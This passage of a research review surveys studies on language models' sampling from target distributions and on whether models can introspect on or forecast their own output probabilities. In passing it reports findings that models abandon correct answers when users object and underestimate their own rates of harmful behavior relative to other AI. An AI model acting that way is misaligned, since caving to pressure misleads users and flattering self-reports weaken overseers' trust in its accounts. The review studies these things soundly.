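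Both kinds worked. When Baldelli and colleagues gave four of the models about the same number of training steps with each, the differences in sampling were too small to distinguish from chance. Example answers therefore need not cause collapse if the answers to the same prompt vary in the right proportions. A data set with only one answer per question remains a plausible reason why example answers reduced variety in OLMo 2 during ordinary post-training.

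The table shows results for five of the models before training, after training on probabilities, and after training on draws. The error is the Wasserstein distance on the new families, divided by the width of the range that contains the middle 90% of the target. The last column gives the share of 100 answers that were distinct, measured on 102 open-ended requests such as naming a random city.

| Model | Error on new families | Different answers to open requests |
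|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.313 / 0.237 / 0.209 | 57% / 45% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 / 0.097 / 0.116 | 11% / 49% / 36% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 / 0.104 / 0.120 | 6% / 40% / 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.168 / 0.196 / 0.186 | 36% / 19% / 18% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 / 0.149 / 0.112 | 36% / 73% / 77% |

A few enormous numbers inflate the errors of Llama and GPT-OSS before training, so Qwen and Gemma give a better measure of the improvement. The larger Qwen and Gemma models ended with less than half their original error on new families of distributions. A perfect sampler would still have a much lower error, about 0.012 on a bell curve after 1,000 draws.

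The gains did not depend on the exact wording of the training prompts. Baldelli and colleagues tried four rewordings, and the trained models did better with the worst of them than the untrained models did with the best. Training also did better than Misaki and Akiba's random-string method.

Greater variety in open-ended answers is weaker evidence of faithful sampling, because a request for a random city has no agreed target distribution. A random weekday is easier to judge because each day should come up about 14% of the time. Qwen3-14B answered "Wednesday" 80% of the time before training, and its most common answer still made up about 40% of responses afterward. In another test, models wrote medical exam questions and had to distribute the correct answers evenly among A, B, C and D. Most models distributed them more evenly after training, but training on probabilities also made seven of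 the models less likely to write a usable question.

Baldelli and colleagues compared their method with that of Zhang and colleagues on four models. On the named distributions, Baldelli and colleagues' method produced token probabilities much closer to the targets. On tasks from Zhang and colleagues' study that neither method had trained on, each method did better on two models. Training on many mathematical distributions therefore had no clear advantage over training on names, fruits and dates for everyday requests.

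### Abilities lost in training

The largest loss in Baldelli and colleagues' experiments was in arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the average score fell from 49% to 32% after training on probabilities and to 41% after training on draws. Scores on MMLU rose slightly on average, whereas supervised training lowered them by 10 points in Arabi and colleagues' experiment. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short, immediate answers makes models less likely to write out the reasoning that arithmetic requires.

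If that explanation is right, the reward method could also make the model worse at arithmetic, because it too trained the model on very short answers. Arabi and colleagues measured general ability only with MMLU and IFEval, so their results don't rule this out.

Training may not be worth the tradeoff when the prompt states the distribution, since an ordinary random number generator is exact and uses almost no compute. Baldelli and colleagues see more use for training when nobody can write down all the valid answers or their probabilities. It is also hardest to check whether the model samples correctly in those cases.

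### What successful training proves

A language model can easily represent a 70/30 split, because the raw scores for "A" and "B" only have to differ by 0.85, with every other token far below them. Learning to set that difference correctly for whatever figures a prompt contains is harder, but the results on new parameters and new opinion questions show that a network can do it, and that the architecture doesn't prevent faithful sampling, at least for targets like these.

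Some distributions may still be harder to produce than others. Without changing the model's weights, *Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) searched for prompts that would produce a given set of token probabilities. The prompts came closest when the target was either very concentrated or very even, and were less accurate in between. A 70/30 split between two tokens is very concentrated compared with an even spread over a whole vocabulary, so it should be among the easier targets, but a distribution over hundreds of possible answers may be harder.

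It is less clear what the models learned, because two explanations would both predict better draws. Training may have connected the models' sampling to the knowledge they use when they state a distribution. Or it may have taught them a new rule for turning the words and numbers in a prompt into token probabilities, unrelated to their statements.

An average improvement can be misleading. Arabi and colleagues trained one copy of the model only on a geometric distribution with a success probability of 0.551. Its excess TV on the 100 targets from new families fell by 33%, as much as after training on 240 targets from 15 families. But this copy ignored the probability in the prompt. It sampled geometric distributions well only when the stated probability was close to 0.551, and its excess TV reached 0.44 for a stated probability of 0.155. Most of its gains came from two families, and it became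 worse on two others.

A copy trained on 16 geometric distributions did use the stated probability, with an excess TV of 0.02 to 0.11 across new values from 0.155 to 0.914. This suggests that varying the figures in training teaches a model to use them. Using figures given in a prompt is still different from using a distribution that the model could state itself.

Two further facts favor a separate rule. First, the reward depends on how well the model's answers match the researchers' target, not on anything the model has stated, so training does not directly reward the model for sampling what it states. Second, training improved the model's own draws but not its written probabilities. When Arabi and colleagues asked the trained model to list outcomes with probabilities and then drew from the list, the excess TV was 0.957, about the same as for the untrained model, while the excess TV of the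 trained model's own draws had fallen to 0.380. This second piece of evidence is weaker because most of the untrained model's single lists were unreadable, so the poor score partly reflects formatting.

The speed of learning, by contrast, suggests that the models had already encoded much of what they needed. Baldelli and colleagues trained each model on probabilities for only 189 steps, which took a median of under two minutes on four processors, and it seems unlikely that a model could learn probability theory that quickly. But what the models had encoded could be general knowledge of the shape of a bell curve, and not necessarily the distribution they would state when asked.

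A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would use distributions that a model states incorrectly, such as a group's answers to an obscure survey question. Researchers could train the model to sample from other distributions, then check whether its draws move toward its own incorrect statement. If they do, sampling and stating probably rely on the same information.

The models were also small by current standards. Arabi and colleagues trained only a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the largest model in any of the three training studies had 27 billion parameters. In Baldelli and colleagues' results, larger models usually sampled better after training. All three studies also trained models to answer without reasoning first.

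The reward method would face another obstacle in a model whose answers have collapsed as far as GPT-4o's. If every answer in a group is "A", all the rewards are equal, so subtracting their average leaves zero for each answer and the model learns nothing. With "A" about 2.5 million times as probable as "B", only about one in every 40,000 groups of 64 answers would contain a "B". Supervised training avoids this problem because it can raise the probability of "B" even if the model never produces one.

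## What models can report about their own output probabilities

When GPT-4o states "70/30", it describes the target in the prompt, not its own behavior. If it were asked how often it would answer "A" over 200 separate calls, the correct reply would be "every time". The two answers differ whenever a model's samples don't match the target, and only asking about the model's own answers tests what it can report about its output probabilities. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o only about the target.

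Survey studies have the same limit, because they ask a model how a group of people answered. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured how poorly such statements describe the model itself. They asked three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters to state the answers of national populations, then read the models' token probabilities for the same World Values Survey questions. On 37% of the questions, the answer a model stated as most common was not the one to which it gave the highest token probability. The stated distributions were slightly more spread out than the human answers, with an average entropy of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.77. The token probabilities were far more concentrated, with an average entropy of 0.17 to 0.51.

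### What a correct statement or a failed draw implies

A correct statement of a target distribution can come from the prompt or from what the model learned about the world, so it isn't evidence that the model can read its own probabilities. A correct forecast of its own answers may not be evidence either, because the model could have read that chatbots often pick 42 and predicted that it would too. To rule this out, researchers look for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same text and records doesn't have.

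A failure to sample shows that a model doesn't control its output probabilities well enough to match the target, but the model may still have information about them. GPT-4o still answered "A" every time on the 70/30 task when the prompt described its past answers, so having that information was not enough to correct the error.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, tested whether models can control their activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) separately from whether they can report them. They told four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to repeat one fixed sentence and maximize a score. A program computed the score from the model's activations, but the prompt didn't explain how. Because the sentence never changed, a model could raise its score only by changing its activations. Over 50 turns, some models raised their scores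 slightly in some settings, but none did so reliably. The experiment measured activations rather than output probabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about sampling.

### Why output probabilities are hard to report

After each step, the decoder feeds only the sampled token back into the network, without its probability. The next step receives the same "A" whether its probability was 0.70 or 0.9999.

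In the standard design, later steps can read intermediate results that the network stored while processing earlier tokens. These results do not include the final probabilities, but they may contain enough information to estimate those probabilities.

An experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 shows that later answers can depend on this stored information. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added an activation pattern representing "bread" to the steps before the word, the model accepted it as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations.

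Forecasting is harder than reporting on a token the model has already produced. The question "How often would you answer 'A' to this prompt?" is a new prompt with its own token probabilities. To answer correctly, the model has to work out how it would respond to the original prompt and convert that into a percentage. If it would normally reason before answering, it also has to average over all the reasoning it might write.

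Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to report its own output probabilities. Geiping (2026) points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that a model never observes its own internal states during training, so it can learn only indirect associations with them. Asking a model about its internal state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask* (2026), requests for numerical ratings shifted the internal state that the researchers wanted to measure.

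### Summaries of a model's own answers

Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether models could summarize the range of answers they would give to factual questions. A good summary might be "most likely Paris, but possibly Marseille" if the model would sometimes answer "Marseille".

To score a summary, Kirchhof and colleagues drew 50 answers from the model and hid a word in another answer. A second model guessed the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contained the same information as the answers, both sets of guesses would have the same probabilities. The score, called SelfReflect, is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities, so a lower score is better.

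They tested 16 models on 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The table gives scores in thousandths for four of the models. In the first column, the "summary" is the model's most likely answer.

| Model | Most likely answer | Direct summary | Reasoning, then summary | Summary of 20 drawn answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
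| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |

For 13 of the 16 models, reasoning about the possible answers and then summarizing them scored worse than giving only the most likely answer. Summarizing 20 sampled answers scored better than giving the most likely answer for every model except the smallest, where the scores were equal. Since the models could write good summaries when given sampled answers, an inability to summarize can't explain the lower scores after reasoning.

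The most likely answer is hard to beat as a summary because many models rarely vary their answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time on half of the questions, so a single answer summarizes those perfectly. On 36% of questions, its reasoned summaries listed several possibilities even though its actual answers all agreed. Models trained to reason at length did no better. QwQ-32B scored 105 with a direct summary and 96 with its most likely answer.

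A model's success at summarizing its drawn answers doesn't depend on privileged access, because anyone can read and summarize them. People who summarized Qwen2.5 72B's answers scored 90, while the model scored 88 on the same questions. Drawing answers first is a practical way to get an accurate description of a model's outcome distribution, but it works by turning hidden probabilities into visible text.

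### Forecasts of a model's own behavior

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models directly how often something would appear in their answers. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a Python function that finds how deeply parentheses are nested. The researchers asked how likely its code was to call any of a list of built-in functions, including `max()`. The model predicted 92%, but only one of five programs did.

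Five programs are too few to measure the rate precisely, since one in five is compatible with anything from about 1% to 72%. But if the true rate were 92%, a result this low would occur about once in 5,000 tests. The model's explanation cited `max()` as the usual way to solve the problem. It used how programmers tend to write this function to predict its own code.

Zeng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how large the error usually is. In their overall results, they compared each model's forecasts with a simple rule that always predicts the model's average behavior, whatever the question. They needed this comparison because a model that changes its answer in only 5% of cases can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no change". The models did somewhat better than the simple rule but were far from perfect. Training improved the forecasts of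 three families of open models, but Zeng and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to privileged access, partly because of tests in which training transferred between models.

A larger comparison suggests that much of what models report about themselves is general knowledge about AI. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models showed behaviors such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They used nine sets of tests and nine models, three of which they ran both with and without reasoning. Each model then predicted its own rates under different conditions. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

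| Information given | Model's forecast about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, same question about AI in general |
| Model's measured rates under other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, outside analyst with the same record |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, same question about AI in general |

The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, received the same record as the model. Its advantage could partly reflect greater ability, since some of the other models were much smaller. But the models also gained nothing from reading their own record rather than another model's, which is hard to explain if they could add private information to it. When models had the exact test questions, the average of other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own forecast did, with a correlation of 0.35.

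Models were also biased in their own favor, estimating rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Neither option is more flattering in a random choice between "A" and "B", so these results may underestimate how well models could forecast such choices.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than others do

The most direct test of privileged access compares a model's statements with its own probabilities and with those of other models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) ran this test on 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They used pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, which made one of the sentences ungrammatical. For each pair, they calculated which sentence the model gave a higher probability, then asked the model which was better English.

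Most models did well on both measures, but the two often disagreed about individual pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So a model's probabilities and its answers about grammar can both be accurate without the answers being reports of the probabilities.

Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of other models. Similar models have similar probabilities, and every model is most similar to itself, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore included models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. After accounting for similarity, they found no special connection between a model's answers and its own probabilities. They also found no evidence of privileged access in a second experiment,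 on which word was likelier to come next.

Training may create an ability that these models lacked. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second letter, without writing out any reasoning, and trained other models to predict the same properties of those answers. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

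Binder and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts reflected a model's probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time. When asked to forecast that letter, a perfectly calibrated model would answer "a" on 70% of calls and "e" on 30%. The researchers drew 20 answers and 20 forecasts for each prompt and compared their frequencies.

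Training Llama on its own behavior reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7 in a test that used lists of animals. GPT-4o, when trained to predict Llama's behavior, had an error of 21.3. Llama's improvement is surprising because the training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, not how often the other answers occurred. Llama improved less on other properties.

This is some of the best evidence that a model's reports can depend on its own output probabilities. But the model never had to state a percentage. The researchers calculated the frequencies from repeated forecasts, so they compared one outcome distribution with another. The model might generate its likely answer internally and report the second letter, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. Such a model could produce "a" 70% of the time without being able to report that probability as a number.

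Song and colleagues point out that similarity could also explain part of the advantage, because Llama and GPT-4o differ in much more than their access to Llama's internal states. Binder and colleagues partly address this with another experiment. They took the version of GPT-4o that could forecast its own answers and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behavior, though none of the new examples included forecasts. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its forecasts matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. The forecasts therefore depended at least partly on the current model, not just on facts memorized in the earlier training.

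The ability was narrow. The trained models couldn't forecast properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a movie review, and Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting when Llama would give in to a user's objection. Binder and colleagues also used the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024), which tests models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. Training improved results on its Predict Tokens task, which resembled the training questions, but didn't consistently improve results on the other tasks.

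Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that, without special training, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a particular word of the model's reply and recognizing which version of a question had produced that reply. The other models came from different families and weren't matched for similarity, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation that Song and colleagues tested.

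One of their tasks comes close to asking for an outcome distribution. GPT-5.2 reasoned its way through an ethical dilemma ten times, which gave the share of runs in which it chose each option. The researchers then asked it to forecast its choice without reasoning. Its forecasts were closer to these shares than the answers it gave when asked to solve the dilemma immediately. They measured distance as

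KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

where *p* is the distribution after reasoning and *q* is the forecast or the immediate answer.

This measure severely penalizes a forecast that gives a low probability to something that often happens. If the model chooses one option 70% of the time after reasoning, an immediate answer that favors it by 99% to 1% has a distance of 0.78, while an even guess has a distance of 0.08. A prompt that makes the model less one-sided would therefore lower the distance even if it revealed nothing about the model's later choices. A comparison with an even guess would be needed to support Naphade and colleagues' view that the result is definitive.

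### Reports of sampling temperature

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini models to write a short text and then judge whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models were sometimes right. Comșa and Shanahan count these correct answers as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the answer.

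Comșa and Shanahan do not count every self-description as introspection. Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then produced the claim that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it has no means of doing. They attribute such reports to imitation of human writers. They consider the temperature report different because an internal property of the system helped to cause it.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that anyone can draw the same conclusion from the text. The paper compares the model to a person who learns they have a fever by reading a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept. The person's report is correct and their body caused it, but they have not introspected.

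Song and colleagues tested what models' temperature reports depend on by asking four GPT and Gemini models for "factual" or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second test, a model judging its own temperature did no better than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence, and none of them did better than chance.

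The rebuttal is convincing about these reports, but it provides little evidence about whether models can access their output probabilities. A model never receives the temperature setting and can only infer it from the text, but it computes the token scores itself. It might therefore have information about its scores even though it can't report the temperature.

### What counts as introspection

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions. The table gives the conditions that five works set for a report to count as introspection.

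| Source | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | The report is accurate, and the internal state helped to cause it |
| Binder and colleagues | The report is correct, and a stronger model with the first model's training data can't give it |
| Song and colleagues | The method is more reliable than anything an outsider could do at the same computational cost |
| Lindsey | The report is accurate, depends on the state through an internal route, and draws on a representation of that state |
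| Singh and colleagues | The model has privileged access and represents its own states as such |

Lindsey's main experiment shows why the last condition is disputed. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so they weren't inferring it from their own text.

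Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model that reports an injected concept may detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept but the researchers left its activations unchanged. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even after the researchers had explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, so their result shows a weakness in the method more than an error in Lindsey's findings.

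In some experiments, a model learns to predict labels that researchers calculated from its activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted these labels as well as the models did. A label calculated from a model's activations can therefore still be easy to predict without access to them.

Privileged access is the more useful condition for research on sampling. If a model could reliably state how often it would answer "A", and no outsider could, the report would be valuable even if the model produced it by simulating itself, without any separate representation of its own states. Singh and colleagues' stricter condition matters for claims that a model monitors itself as people are thought to.

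### Training a model to report token probabilities

Geiping avoids part of the dispute by asking models about quantities that a researcher can check exactly. These include the entropy of the model's distribution at a certain point in the text, the third most likely token there, and the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Geiping trained several open models to answer such questions, mainly LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which has 8 billion parameters.

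The correct answers change as training changes the model, so the program recalculated them from the current version at every step. With outdated answers, the model could improve only by guessing from the text. To further discourage guessing, the program gave an example a tenth of the usual weight if a simple table based on the word in question would have predicted the answer.

The models learned to answer most kinds of question, including questions about token probabilities and entropy, and kept most of their general abilities. When training had changed the correct answer, they mostly gave the new one. This suggests that the information is available to the network and that training can teach a model to report it.

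The reports had limited precision. Some questions were about routing, the step that selects which specialized parts of the network, called experts, process a token. When two experts were almost tied, tiny rounding differences determined which one the network used. The trained model could name one of the two but couldn't tell which had been used.

Geiping's questions are about tokens already in the text, whose probabilities the network has just computed. Reporting those probabilities is easier than predicting answers to a new prompt. But on a random-choice prompt with a one-token answer, a model trained this way could answer "A" and then report whether "A" had a probability of 0.70 or 0.9999.

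### A test on random choices

These studies asked models about facts, grammar, code, dilemmas and ordinary text. Random-choice prompts would test sampling better, because the model's own frequencies can be far from the target. A researcher would first measure how often a model answers "A" in many independent calls. In a fresh call, the researcher would then show the model the same prompt and ask what percentage of its answers would be "A", without letting it generate any answers first.

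GPT-4o gave the likelier answer 100% of the time on the 70/30 target, so a forecast of 70% would be wrong by 30 percentage points. But a model could correctly forecast 100% without knowing its own probabilities, by applying the general rule that chatbots give the likelier answer. Prompts with less predictable results would be more informative. GPT-5.4, for example, answered "A" about 83% of the time on this target, which neither the target nor the general rule would predict. Asking for a random number would also be informative, because the most common answer varies between models. When Jang and colleagues asked five other models for a random number from 1 to 100, the models' most common answers were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1, so a forecast based on what AI models usually choose would often be wrong.

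Other models should answer the same question about the first model, as in Binder and colleagues' study. At least one should be a near copy of the first, such as a version trained from a different random initialization, to rule out similarity as the explanation.

A stricter version would change the model's probabilities without changing the prompt. Jang and colleagues' blends of the base and post-trained Qwen2.5 already do this, since the probability of the top answer rose with the post-trained model's share of the weights. If the blends had access to their own probabilities, their forecasts should rise in the same way. An observer who saw only the prompt couldn't tell the blends apart. The researcher would also have to check that every blend could answer ordinary questions about percentages, since the base model might fail the test simply because it couldn't.

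| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Forecasts match the target, whatever the model does | The model is describing the prompt |
| Forecasts match its answers, but other models forecast them equally well | The model is using general knowledge about AI |
| Forecasts follow changes in its weights and are better than a near copy's | The model has information about its own probabilities |

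If a model had information about its own output probabilities and still answered "A" every time, its sampling failure would come from poor control over its answers. If its forecasts were wrong, it might lack the information or be unable to turn it into a percentage. Geiping's training method could help separate these possibilities. If brief training on unrelated text made the model's forecasts of its random choices accurate, it probably had the information before the training.
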